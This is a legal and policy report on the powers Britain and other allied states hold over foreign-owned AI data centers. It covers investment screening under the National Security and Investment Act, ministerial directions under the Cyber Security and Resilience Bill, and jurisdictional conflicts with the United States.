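# Emergency and Investment-Screening Powers of Allied States over Foreign-Owned AI Data Centers

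## Which government powers reach a foreign-owned data center

Companies train and run large AI models on AI clusters, which are groups of specialized chips, often many thousands, that sit in one or more data centers and work together as one machine. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the United States' share of advanced clusters at almost three-quarters in May 2025. American companies also build abroad, partly because power and permits are hard to get quickly at home and waiting is expensive. In the paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life.

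When a company or government relies on an AI cluster in a friendly country, that country's laws determine what its government can do to the cluster. The country where the cluster is located is the host state. The owner state is the country where the company that owns or operates the data center has its headquarters, here usually the United States. Between them, Britain, Canada, Norway, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands have laws that allow the government to block the purchase of a business, give orders to the company that runs a site, close the site and take it over.

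### The parties at one site

Some AI data centers have a single owner for everything on site. Many others involve at least five parties: a landowner, a facility operator, an owner of the chips, an AI company that uses them, and an electricity supplier. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a 2026 note to the law firm's clients, adds many financiers, some of whom have lent against the chips. In third-party operated data centers, one company houses the equipment of many others. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, these facilities make up more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity.

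A government that wants to stop the work can act through any of the five parties. It can bar the landowner from renewing the lease, order the operator to switch off the servers, forbid the chip owner to rent out the chips, forbid the AI company to use them, or have the electricity supplier cut the power. It may not need a law about AI or data centers to do so. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers list zoning approvals, environmental permits, water rights and grid connections among a site's essential needs, and national, provincial and municipal authorities each control some of them. The lawyers also note that the host state's bargaining position improves once the money has been spent, because a campus that depends on a particular substation cannot be moved.

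Whether a company can move its work to another data center depends on what the cluster is doing. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) ranks AI workloads by how easily an operator can shift them. Training a model is the hardest to move, because thousands of chips have to exchange results in step and delays between distant sites would disrupt that synchronization. Answering users' requests ranks in the middle, because a company can run copies of a finished model in several places but wants them near the users. Work that can wait, such as analyzing a stored batch of data, is the easiest to move. An order that stops one site therefore disrupts a training run most, unless the owner has another cluster of similar size sitting idle.

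### Four kinds of power

Investment screening is government review of a purchase or a new investment, with power to block it, attach conditions or undo it. The United States has used its screening law to unwind a Chinese company's purchase of the dating app Grindr and to reject a Chinese bid for the payments company MoneyGram (Chander 2026, *The National Security Internet*). Screening requires a transaction, so it may not reach a company that has owned its data center for years and is not selling anything. Some screening laws also do not cover new-build investments, where a foreign company builds a facility instead of buying one.

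A direction is a binding order requiring an operator to do something or stop doing it, while the owner keeps the property. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister issue directions on national security grounds, according to *Meeting the cyber security challenge* by the law firm BCLP. A direction doesn't have to be triggered by a sale, so it can apply to an owner who has held the property for a decade.

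Requisition is the compulsory taking of property, or of its use, in an emergency, with or without payment. A takeover power lets the state or its agents run a facility in the operator's place, as the British government did with British Steel, a steelmaker with a Chinese owner. Taking over an AI cluster differs from taking over a steelworks because the owner may be able to lock the chips or encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from another country.

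Finally, a government can shut down a site or service without anyone taking over its operation. An American law of April 2024 required TikTok's Chinese owners to sell the app or see it banned. Laws unrelated to foreign ownership can also cause a shutdown. In autumn 2022, when gas was short after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, British officials drew up a worst-case plan for rolling power cuts. Industry representatives warned that data centers were not exempt, according to The Record's *UK designates the data center sector part of its ‘Critical National Infrastructure’*. The plan was not needed because the winter was mild.

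These categories partly overlap. A direction to stop all work has the same effect as a shutdown, and a screening decision can force an owner out, as requisition can. The legal basis still matters to the owner because it determines what must happen before the government may act, how long the measure lasts, whether a court can review it and whether the owner receives compensation.

### Why a designation may give no power

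Governments also designate some facilities as critical infrastructure, meaning that the country depends on them. Sometimes this designation is only a policy label and carries no powers of its own. Britain designated its data centers and cloud services in September 2024, putting them in the same category as energy and water. In the ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), the government said it would have better "visibility and engagement" with the industry and would look for areas where it could help. The statement named no new power to enter a site, give an order or close a facility.

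People in the industry told The Record that the announcement was mostly a statement of intent. Its practical measures favored the operators, giving them a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and exemption from power cuts of the kind officials had planned in 2022.

Eighteen months later, Britain still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience in data centers, as the UK government acknowledged in *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed, was to create these duties and give the regulator powers to inspect and fine. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that even after royal assent, the bill's provisions take effect only when ministers bring them into force through secondary legislation. An owner can therefore learn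 very little from a designation until a statute that attaches duties or powers to it is in force.

### Two governments with a claim to one site

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules, apply them and enforce them. States claim it on several grounds, two of which matter for data centers.

The territorial principle gives a state authority over conduct within its territory or with substantial effects there. The host state therefore has authority over the data center's building, power line and staff, and over any local subsidiary the American company has set up. The UN International Law Commission's *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) describes claims of authority beyond a state's borders as once exceptional but increasingly common, and lists the growth of multinational corporations among the causes.

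The nationality principle gives a state authority over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. According to a text on the website of the American Society of International Law, the reason is that nationals have a duty to obey their state's laws even when they are abroad. The US government can therefore reach a data center in another country by giving an order to the American parent company, which can pass it down to the subsidiary.

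Both governments can therefore make rules for the same site, but a state generally may not enforce its law on another state's territory. The host state can send inspectors or police to the site. The owner's home state can fine the parent company or prosecute its executives at home, but it cannot send marshals abroad to keep the data center running.

If the two governments give opposite orders, the company faces what lawyers call an absolute conflict of laws, which it has no easy way to resolve. Chander, writing about orders to hand over or withhold personal data, expects each country's courts to enforce their own country's law. Some governments try to avoid the conflict by keeping foreign-controlled companies out of sensitive work, a demand Chander calls "immunity from foreign jurisdiction." The French standard for secure cloud services, for instance, caps the stake any single shareholder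 from outside the European Union can hold in a provider at 24 percent, and the combined stake of all such shareholders at 39 percent.

A state can have a legal claim to a cluster without being able to control it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, argue that whether a claim turns into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and change it. A host state can stop a foreign cluster fairly easily, by switching it off or locking the doors, but using the cluster is much harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host does not automatically control the models a company trains on its soil, and that a model running in a local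 data center falls behind without the provider's updates.

### How many data centers are in this position

Richardson and colleagues also tried to count the data centers abroad that the owner state could reach through the operator. They searched 193 countries and recorded 775 projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about whether each country had "any sovereign compute projects," then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and trade databases. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

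The projects, some of them only planned, total $360 billion. A company was counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

| Who operates the project | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
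| Domestic company (neither American nor Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but their projects are larger. In 26 countries, all the investment that could be tied to an American or Chinese operator was tied to an American one.

The largest gap in the data is the 36 percent of investment for which the researchers could not name an operator. The American share of the total could be anywhere from 48 percent, if American companies run none of those projects, to 84 percent, if they run them all. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75 percent. The researchers also use investment to estimate computing power, although the costs of land, labor and imported equipment vary by country, and they warn that public information on Chinese projects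 is limited. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have skewed the sample by missing ordinary commercial ones. The data are also old for this industry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026, nearly twice the value of everything in the dataset.

Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's computing the United States could claim authority over on either ground. They take an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is on American soil and add 48 percent of the remainder, which gives 76 percent. For AI data centers they add 56 percent of the remainder and get 80 percent. The second estimate is shaky because the 54 percent figure covers data centers in general. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put three-quarters of advanced AI clusters in the United States, which would raise the estimate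 to about 89 percent. If American companies operate nothing in China, which has 14 percent of those clusters, it falls to about 81 percent, so the original 80 percent may be roughly right by chance. The broader finding that large data centers outside the United States quite often have American operators looks more reliable than any of these numbers.

None of this reduces the host states' authority. Each of the 775 projects is on some government's territory, and Washington also has a claim over the American-run ones. There are also many possible hosts. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a separate count of cloud regions, which are groups of large, linked data centers. Researchers found 132 regions with AI chips, in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suited to training.

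### Three meanings of "secure"

Security for a cluster abroad can mean different things, one of which is protection against theft or attack by outsiders, such as a spy who copies the model weights, a saboteur or a drone. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. Guards, encryption and air defense can protect against such threats, and a friendly host state is usually on the owner's side.

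Security can also mean protection from interference by the host state itself. Brookings researchers treat this as a separate problem that arises even with close allies, because a host government may have legal authority to make companies disclose data or change how they operate.

The third is security against loss of access when the owner needs the cluster. Loss of access overlaps with interference, but either can happen without the other. A host state can order an inspection or a security upgrade while the chips keep running, and a general power cut can interrupt a training run even if no official intended it. Access can also be at risk before a government issues any order. Brookings warns that a host could use American dependence on its sites as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share of the world's computing would be enough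 to do real harm, provided the threat to switch it off were credible.

This section covers two risks, interference by the host state and loss of access. Moving a cluster home to the United States does not eliminate either risk, because it also has emergency powers and power cuts.

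## Britain: reviewing and undoing data center purchases

Britain screens acquisitions under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which came into force on 4 January 2022 and applies to buyers of any nationality, including British buyers. The Act gives the decisions to "the Secretary of State," but in practice the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, makes them. Louise Haigh took over that post in July 2026, according to *UK FDI*, a note on the regime by the law firm White & Case.

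### What counts as a purchase

The Act applies when someone gains control of a company (or almost any other organization) or of an asset. A buyer gains control of a company each time its shares or votes rise above 25 percent, rise above 50 percent, or reach 75 percent. An owner that raises its stake in a data center operator from 30 to 60 percent can therefore face a new review. A buyer also gains control if it acquires enough votes to pass or block resolutions, or a smaller stake that gives it material influence over the company's policy. Reed Smith's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a guide to data center deals, puts the threshold for material influence as low as 15 percent.

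Britain can review the purchase of a foreign company if that company does business in the United Kingdom or supplies customers there. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a running list, includes an order on TransDigm Inc.'s purchase of Iceman Holdco, Inc., both American companies.

The assets the Act covers are land, moveable goods, and information or techniques with economic value, such as source code and algorithms. A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring any right that allows it to use the asset, to use it more than before, or to direct how it is used. This definition is broad enough to include a lease and, read literally, renting a rack of chips for a month. The Act does not list model weights as an example, but they probably qualify because they are commercially valuable information.

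Ministers can review acquisitions, but not construction in itself. A company that builds a data center on land it already controls, with equipment it already owns, acquires nothing for them to review. But most builders have to buy or lease a site and acquire chips, and ministers can review either transaction if they suspect a security risk. Gaining control of an asset through a permit can also lead to a review. One order on the government's list concerns an 80-megawatt battery storage system that KXP Immingham Limited gained control of through the grant of an electricity generation licence.

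| Event | Can ministers review it? | Must the buyer notify them first? |
|---|---|---|
| Building on land the company already controls | No | No |
| Buying or leasing a site | Yes | No |
| Buying or renting chips | Yes | No |
| Acquiring a copy of model weights | Probably | No |
| Taking a small stake with material influence over an operator | Yes | No |
| Taking more than 25% of an operator | Yes | Only if its activities are on the mandatory list |

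The Act also applies when an American owner wants to sell its British data center business. Ministers can review the buyer and stop the sale.

### From notice to final order

Regulations list 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including defence, artificial intelligence and data infrastructure. Anyone who crosses one of the share or voting thresholds in a company active in those areas must notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval is void, although the parties can ask ministers to validate it afterwards. Notice is voluntary for all other deals. Reed Smith's lawyers recommend giving notice where a data center supports sensitive functions, or where a deal structured as an asset sale would have needed notice as a share sale.

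Once officials accept a notice as complete, ministers have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full review. To call it in, they need only a reasonable suspicion that it may create a risk to national security. The full review lasts another 30 working days, and ministers can add 45 more. The whole process can therefore take 105 working days, or about five months, not counting time the government spends waiting for information it has demanded. The minister and the buyer must agree on any further extension.

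During the review, ministers can make an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would prejudice the outcome. For a data center, the order could bar the buyer from accessing customer data or moving the servers.

To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the purchase creates a security risk, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The order can block the purchase, undo it or attach conditions. It can also appoint someone to run or supervise the business's activities, which is close to a takeover power, but the minister can use it only in connection with a purchase. The order can control what a company does abroad if that company does business in Britain, so it could bind an American parent's staff in the United States.

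A final order has no maximum duration. It lasts until the date written into it or until a minister revokes it, and ministers must keep it under review. The part of the Act that creates these orders contains no right to compensation. Ministers may choose to give financial assistance as a consequence of a final order if the Treasury agrees.

### How far back ministers can reach

Ministers can call in a completed purchase for review within six months of becoming aware of it, and no later than five years after it happened. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer failed to give a mandatory notice. Ministers can call in each purchase only once, unless someone gave them false or misleading information.

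The Act also covers deals made before it took effect, back to 12 November 2020. If ministers learned of such a deal only after the Act took effect, their five-year period runs from January 2022, so they will lose their power over the last of these deals in early January 2027.

In December 2021 FTDI Holding, a British company ultimately owned by Chinese state-backed funds, bought 80.2 percent of a British chip firm. The government later ordered it to sell the stake. FTDI challenged the order, and in July 2025 the High Court ruled on when a minister counts as "aware" of a purchase, according to DWF's *High Court clarifies timing rules under the NSI Act 2021* (2025). The government's list of orders, last updated in April 2026, does not show that the order has been revoked.

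The awareness rule probably helps the owners of large AI clusters. A government that has publicly welcomed an American company's new campus would have trouble arguing, three years later, that it had only just learned of the land purchase. Once the time limits expire, the Act gives ministers no power over an owner until another acquisition takes place, so they need a different law to give orders to an existing operator.

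Anyone seeking judicial review of a decision normally has 28 days to file a claim. The court considers whether the minister acted lawfully, so a judge can't set the order aside just because they would have weighed the risk differently.

Completing a notifiable deal without approval, or breaching an order, can bring up to five years in prison. The government can instead impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $300 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $15 billion. Breaching an order can also bring a penalty of up to £200,000 or 0.1 percent of turnover for each day the breach continues. However, the government found 42 potential cases of completing a deal without approval in the year to March 2026 and imposed no penalties, according to *It's that time of the year again*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters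 (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026).

### The change announced in March 2026

Under the existing regulations, the buyer of a data center company must notify the government only if the company does certain kinds of work. The main ones are handling data for listed public authorities, connecting telecoms networks to each other, and linking them to undersea cables. Some data centers are also covered by other parts of the regulations, for instance because they hold secret government material. Buying an operator that only rents space to commercial AI companies may not require notice.

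On 12 March 2026 ministers confirmed that they would extend the rule to all third-party operated data centers and to certain cloud providers and managed service providers (companies that run other organizations' IT systems). The UK Government set out the plan in its response to a public consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026).

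Several respondents asked for a threshold that would exclude data centers with little bearing on national security. Ministers refused because a small data center can be critical to the work it supports, and because a single buyer could acquire many sites that each fall below the threshold. If the threshold were 10 megawatts, for example, a buyer could assemble 100 megawatts from twenty 5-megawatt sites without having to notify anyone.

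The new category still leaves out some AI clusters. In a November 2026 briefing for the House of Commons Library, Adam Clark distinguishes third-party sites from data centers that one organization owns and operates for itself. A cluster that an AI company owns, runs and uses alone is not third-party operated, so a buyer of that company would have to notify only if the purchase fell under another category, such as artificial intelligence or cloud services. The planned data center rule also covers purchases of companies, not assets, so a buyer who took only the building and servers would still have no duty to notify.

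Ministers do not appear to have made the new regulations yet. In March Darren Jones, then the responsible minister, intended to bring them to Parliament "later this year." In July Linklaters' lawyers described the reform as in "hiatus" ahead of a change of prime minister. On 28 September *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary by Dan Spacie for the defence think tank RUSI, still called the changes "subject to secondary legislation." As of December 2026, they are best treated as announced policy that is not yet in force. Gowling WLG's *UK National Security and Investment Act reforms* notes that the old regulations apply until new ones replace them.

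The effect on the number of notices may be small. The government estimates that the whole package could result in anywhere from about 10 fewer to about 35 more notices a year (Taylor Wessing, 2026). A few respondents thought the data center figure was too low. The government admitted that the change was hard to predict but kept its estimate.

### How often ministers intervene

The government received 1,324 notices in the year to March 2026, up 16 percent, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It reviewed 1,220 and called in 54 (4.4 percent). It also called in six deals that nobody had notified, which officials found by monitoring the market, according to the law firm Bristows. That made 60 call-ins in total. Over the same year, the government issued nine final orders, one of which blocked a deal by a Chinese buyer.

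| Buyer's origin | Share of accepted notices | Share of call-ins | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 72% | 52% | 5 |
| United States | 28% | 23% | 2 |
| China | 2% | 30% | 3 |

The columns overlap because a deal can have buyers from several countries. American buyers were involved in about 14 call-ins, slightly fewer than expected from their share of notices. Chinese buyers' share of call-ins was fifteen times their share of notices. Judging by one year's figures, an American company buying a British data center business therefore has a fairly small chance of a full review and a very small chance of a refusal.

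There is little evidence that ministers are especially strict about data infrastructure. It was relevant to three of the nine final orders, but Mitchell and colleagues also report that it was involved in 27 percent of the 44 deals cleared after a full review, or about 12. So about one in five completed reviews in that area ended in an order, against roughly one in six overall, and the numbers are too small for that difference to mean much.

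### What the conditions look like

Most orders let the deal stand but change how the buyer may run the business. For example, the American company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, a British quantum computing firm, subject to conditions.

In another 2025 order, on QD Oxford UK Limited's purchase of Oxford Nanoscience, ministers required the business to keep manufacturing in Britain and supplying from there. According to RUSI's commentary, the concern was that Britain could lose assured access to an important capability, and similar concerns had shaped earlier orders. A data center can't easily be moved abroad, but its computing capacity can go to customers anywhere. The equivalent condition for an AI cluster would probably be to keep some of that capacity available to British users.

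Orders can also cover many companies in a corporate group. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026), an April notice about a telecoms company, names the buyer and the target, together with all their subsidiaries and affiliates. A data center order written that way could bind an American parent as well as its local company.

For data centers, Reed Smith's lawyers expect ministers to limit who can see sensitive information, require direct control by a British company, and require security-cleared British citizens to protect the data or monitor compliance. They also think ministers could require existing public contracts to continue. An owner could accept most of these conditions, but they would make it less free to run the site from headquarters or use all the chips for its own training runs.

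### Is the regime predictable?

Spacie concludes that the regime is selective and has become neither more nor less permissive. The main evidence for stability is the call-in rate, which was 4.4 percent in 2023–24, 4.5 percent in 2024–25 and 4.4 percent in 2025–26. Outright prohibitions fell from five in 2022–23 to none in 2023–24, and there was one in each of the next two years.

Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) suggests that the fall in final orders from 17 to nine may mean the government is becoming more selective. That seems too strong a conclusion, because there were only five orders in 2023–24, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act*, and the total has since risen and fallen without an obvious trend.

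The case against predictability is that it's hard to know what ministers will decide to protect. The sections of the Act that create the call-in and order powers don't define national security. Ministers must publish a statement of how they expect to use the call-in power, but it doesn't bind them. Spacie argues that as Britain's idea of sovereignty changes, ministers will change their view of which companies and foreign dependencies are too important to leave uncontrolled. Political concern about dependence on American technology has already grown since President Trump's re-election.

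AI data centers are an obvious candidate for review. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (October 2026) warns against using them in a way that is "reliant almost entirely on other countries" and estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by 2030. Britain now has about 2 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds. It probably can't build that much without foreign money, which is a good reason not to frighten American owners and other investors. But ministers who justify the sites as a source of secure national access also have a reason to insist on that access when a site changes hands.

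The statistics can't settle the disagreement because they stop in March 2026, before Andy Burnham became prime minister. They are decent evidence that ministers will keep reviewing few deals and blocking almost none, but much weaker evidence about the conditions an American company would have to accept to buy a large AI cluster.

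## Britain: orders to operators under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In September 2024 the British government added data centers to its list of critical national infrastructure, as a sub-sector of communications. In Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 12th November 2025* (2025), a record of parliamentary business, a minister says the government did this because losing a data center could severely affect essential services, national defence or the functioning of the state. According to Current±'s *Government designates data centres as critical national infrastructure*, the government expected the new status to make data safer during power outages, cyber attacks and bad weather.

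The listing brought no legal duties or powers. To illustrate this gap, the UK government cites the failure of two data centers serving a hospital trust during a heatwave in July 2022, which took down most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create duties for operators and let ministers give them binding orders, whether or not the site is being sold.

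### Which data centers the bill covers

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already set security rules for energy, transport, health and drinking water companies and for some digital services. It would extend them to data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts for enterprise data centers, which serve only the company that owns them. Rated IT load is the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation, so it excludes cooling.

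An AI cluster large enough to train a leading model passes either threshold easily. The bill, unlike the planned screening category for third-party operated data centers, therefore covers a cluster that an AI company owns and uses alone. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan tells MPs that a data center below the threshold could still be regulated as a "critical supplier" if essential services depend on it. The main exemptions are for sites that the intelligence agencies run and services that handle secret or top secret government data.

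The bill defines a data center service as providing a hall for IT equipment, together with the electricity, cooling, physical security and backup systems, so the duties fall on whoever runs the facility. A company that owns chips in a rented hall, or trains a model on them, doesn't automatically have the same duties, though it may have others as a digital service provider, a managed service provider or a critical supplier.

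Operators would have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, within three months of becoming subject to the rules. They would also have to manage security risks, tell Ofcom about a significant incident within 24 hours, and submit a full report within 72 hours. Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose fines. It could use these ordinary regulatory powers without showing a threat to national security.

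### Not yet law in December 2026

The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. MPs debated its remaining stages on 16 June 2026, the House of Lords debated it on 14 July, and MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described it as progressing through Parliament. The bill is therefore best treated as close to passing.

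After royal assent, ministers would still have to make regulations on how to calculate a company's turnover for penalties before bringing the power to give orders into force. Viscount Camrose and two other peers wanted to hold back most of the bill until the government had published parts of its national cyber action plan. No minister has used the power, and no operator has tested it in court.

A House of Lords committee wanted ministers to widen the scope of cyber security rules and give regulators enough resources to enforce them, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). By then, the bill had been in development for more than five years.

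### How a direction works

Clause 43 would let the Secretary of State order a regulated company to take or refrain from an action. The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, describes two conditions. A security or operational compromise of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, must create a risk to national security. The minister must also judge the order necessary and proportionate, which would normally mean considering other ways to get the same result and the economic harm the order would do.

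UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), the official paper of changes for debate in the Lords in September, defines "compromise" to include anything that compromises the security, availability, functionality or reliability of a system, or causes it to lose data. This definition is broader than hacking, so a failed cooling system or a bad software update could qualify, provided the consequences endangered national security.

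The policy paper gives a more conventional example. A hostile state's hackers have got into an operator's network and are using its own software tools, so their activity looks like normal administration. The minister orders the operator to confirm that the hackers are there and, if necessary, remove them. According to the paper, ministers can't order this today, even if they find the kind of Chinese intrusion that the United States reported in its water, energy and transport networks in February 2024.

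The minister must consult the company before giving a direction and lay a copy before Parliament afterwards. The minister can skip either step for reasons of national security, and can also withhold the copy from Parliament if laying it would cause unreasonable commercial harm. The minister can also forbid the company to disclose the direction. If that ban made no exception for the parent company, the managers of a British subsidiary might be unable to tell their American headquarters why they had changed how the site runs.

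MPs have argued about who would see a secret direction. On 10 February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether someone in Parliament could examine directions even where national security required redactions, and the minister answered "Yes." Two weeks later Spencer raised the answer again in a point of order (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026).

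#### Penalties and review

The minister decides whether the company has complied, and can ask or order the regulator to gather the evidence. For a data center, Ofcom would probably demand documents and inspect the site. If the minister has reasonable grounds to think the company is in breach, the minister notifies the company and gives it a chance to respond. The minister can then issue a "confirmation decision" ordering the company to comply immediately, pay a penalty, or both.

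The maximum penalty is 10 percent of turnover or £17 million, whichever is higher. A continuing breach can be fined up to £100,000 a day. Breaking a secrecy requirement or withholding information carries a penalty of up to £10 million, or £50,000 a day.

A fine of 10 percent of turnover would be $30 billion for an American group with annual sales of $300 billion, but £40 million if only the sales of a British subsidiary with turnover of £400 million counted. The government intends to presume that only the turnover of the company that received the direction counts, and to list factors that would justify considering the rest of the group. Those factors will be in the regulations on turnover, so an owner can't yet work out how large a fine it could face.

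The daily penalty alone might not deter operators much. It comes to £36.5 million a year, far less than the roughly $550 million that a one-year delay can cost a 100-megawatt site. A company that refused to stop a large training run would have more reason to fear the turnover penalty and the damage to its relations with the government, which controls its permits.

Companies can seek judicial review of a direction or penalty. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment that would add a stronger remedy at the enforcement stage. A company could appeal a confirmation decision or penalty to the Upper Tribunal within 28 days, and would not have to pay the penalty in the meantime. The tribunal would decide the case on its merits and could substitute its own decision. The Lords Constitution Committee had recommended a right of appeal of this kind. The amendment does not cover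 the original direction, so a company that wanted a tribunal to reconsider it would have to disobey it first.

The bill provides for ministers to review, vary and revoke directions. The policy paper mentions neither a maximum duration nor compensation for a company that loses business by complying.

### What ministers could order at an AI cluster

Whether a minister could stop a training run depends mainly on the reason for stopping it. Suppose hackers working for a hostile state have reached the servers that hold a model's weights, and the operator can't remove the hackers while the system is running. An order to disconnect the cluster for a few days would fit the wording of the Bill well. The operator's systems are compromised, theft of the weights could plausibly endanger national security, and a short pause is proportionate if nothing milder would work.

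Clause 43 probably doesn't allow ministers to stop a training run on a secure cluster just because they think the model will be dangerous once trained. A dangerous model isn't in itself a compromise of the system that trains it. A government amendment in the September paper strengthens this reading by requiring a direction to aim at reducing the particular national security risk that the compromise creates. A general wish to slow AI development, or to free up electricity for homes, would not meet that test.

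In a rented data hall, the facility operator can cut the power but may have no way to pause one customer's training run without affecting others. An order to shut down the whole building would be harder to justify as proportionate if hospitals or banks also had servers there.

Reserving computing power for the state looks harder still. If an attack knocked out half of an operator's capacity, a minister could probably order the operator to serve hospitals and the power grid before its commercial customers, since a direction can include steps to limit the effects on essential activities. But if the attack disabled a government data center elsewhere, the American-owned cluster would not have been compromised, and the direction power would be a poor basis for commandeering its chips. Ministers would have to negotiate a contract or use a law meant for wider emergencies, such as the Civil Contingencies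 Act 2004.

Cutting off a foreign parent's access falls somewhere between these cases. An American company usually has permission to manage its own subsidiary's systems, so its remote access is not "unauthorised." But if the parent credibly threatened to switch off a cluster that British essential services rely on, that would be a threat to the system's availability and could meet the first condition, even if the parent were only obeying a US government order. The minister could then tell the subsidiary to block remote shutdown commands. The August amendments would give ministers an easier way to do this.

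### Banning a supplier's products

In August 2026 the government proposed letting ministers order companies not to use risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). The text, which is in the September amendment paper under the name of the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra, calls these orders "vendor-related directions."

A minister could give a company an order if its use, or possible use, of someone else's goods, services or facilities could create a risk to national security. The order could forbid the company to install a product, restrict how the company uses it, or require the company to disable or remove it. It could apply to actions outside Britain, and the supplier could be based anywhere. The minister would also have to consider the order necessary and proportionate.

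| | Direction under clause 43 | Supplier direction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A compromise of the recipient's systems, or the threat of one, that endangers national security | A national security risk from products or services the recipient uses or might use |
| Whom the minister consults | The recipient and other relevant parties | The recipient, the supplier and other appropriate people |
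| What becomes public | A copy goes to Parliament | A notice with a summary, plus yearly figures |

In both cases, ministers could limit consultation and publication for national security reasons. The same penalty scheme would apply, and the amendments do not provide compensation for the customer or the supplier.

For an American-owned cluster, the mildest likely use is an order to replace some networking equipment or a battery system from a Chinese manufacturer, which might be expensive but would leave the owner in control. An order could also ban the American company itself as a supplier. If ministers told British banks and energy companies to stop using its cloud service, the cluster could keep training models but would lose those customers.

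The amendments could also cover software, remote administration or security updates that a parent company provides to its British subsidiary, because the parent is legally a separate person providing services. A minister who thought those services created a security risk could order the subsidiary to stop using them, without having to show that anyone had compromised the cluster or threatened to. This argument wouldn't work if the American company ran the site itself through a British branch, because there would be only one legal person. Even if the order were lawful, the cluster might stop working if its chips or software need regular authorization from the United States.

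Another amendment would let ministers require companies to refer certain planned transactions before going ahead. Regulations would define these by the type of deal, its value, the supplier's identity or its importance to an essential service. Unlike investment screening, which covers the buyer of a business or asset, this scheme would cover a company's suppliers, so a contract for chips or cloud services could need clearance even when ownership of the data center doesn't change.

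#### Reaching companies outside the existing rules

The government also proposed extending clause 43 to companies not otherwise subject to the security rules. Ministers could name a company in regulations if it carries on an activity they consider essential to the economy or daily life, or if it supplies goods or services without which such an activity would be at risk of disruption. This is probably the most important change for AI clusters, because clause 43 could then apply to the chip owner or AI company as well as the facility operator.

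Both Houses of Parliament would normally have to approve the regulations in advance. In an urgent case, ministers could make them immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. Anything ministers had already done under them would remain valid. An AI company with no duties under the bill could therefore receive a binding order within a week.

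None of these amendments names a country. To inform ministers' decisions, Viscount Camrose and colleagues proposed a register of foreign powers that threaten British networks, including any that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had confirmed as responsible for attacks in the previous seven years. Even with the register, the wording would not exempt an American supplier.

So far the government has resisted using the bill against foreign technology in general. In June MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a "digital sovereignty strategy" that would have covered the risks of relying on foreign technologies, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Baroness Ludford then proposed a similar clause in the Lords, with the specific aim of reducing the government's strategic dependence on foreign-owned suppliers. The June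 vote suggests that ministers don't currently want to use these powers against American companies as a group, but it doesn't limit what a later government could do with them.

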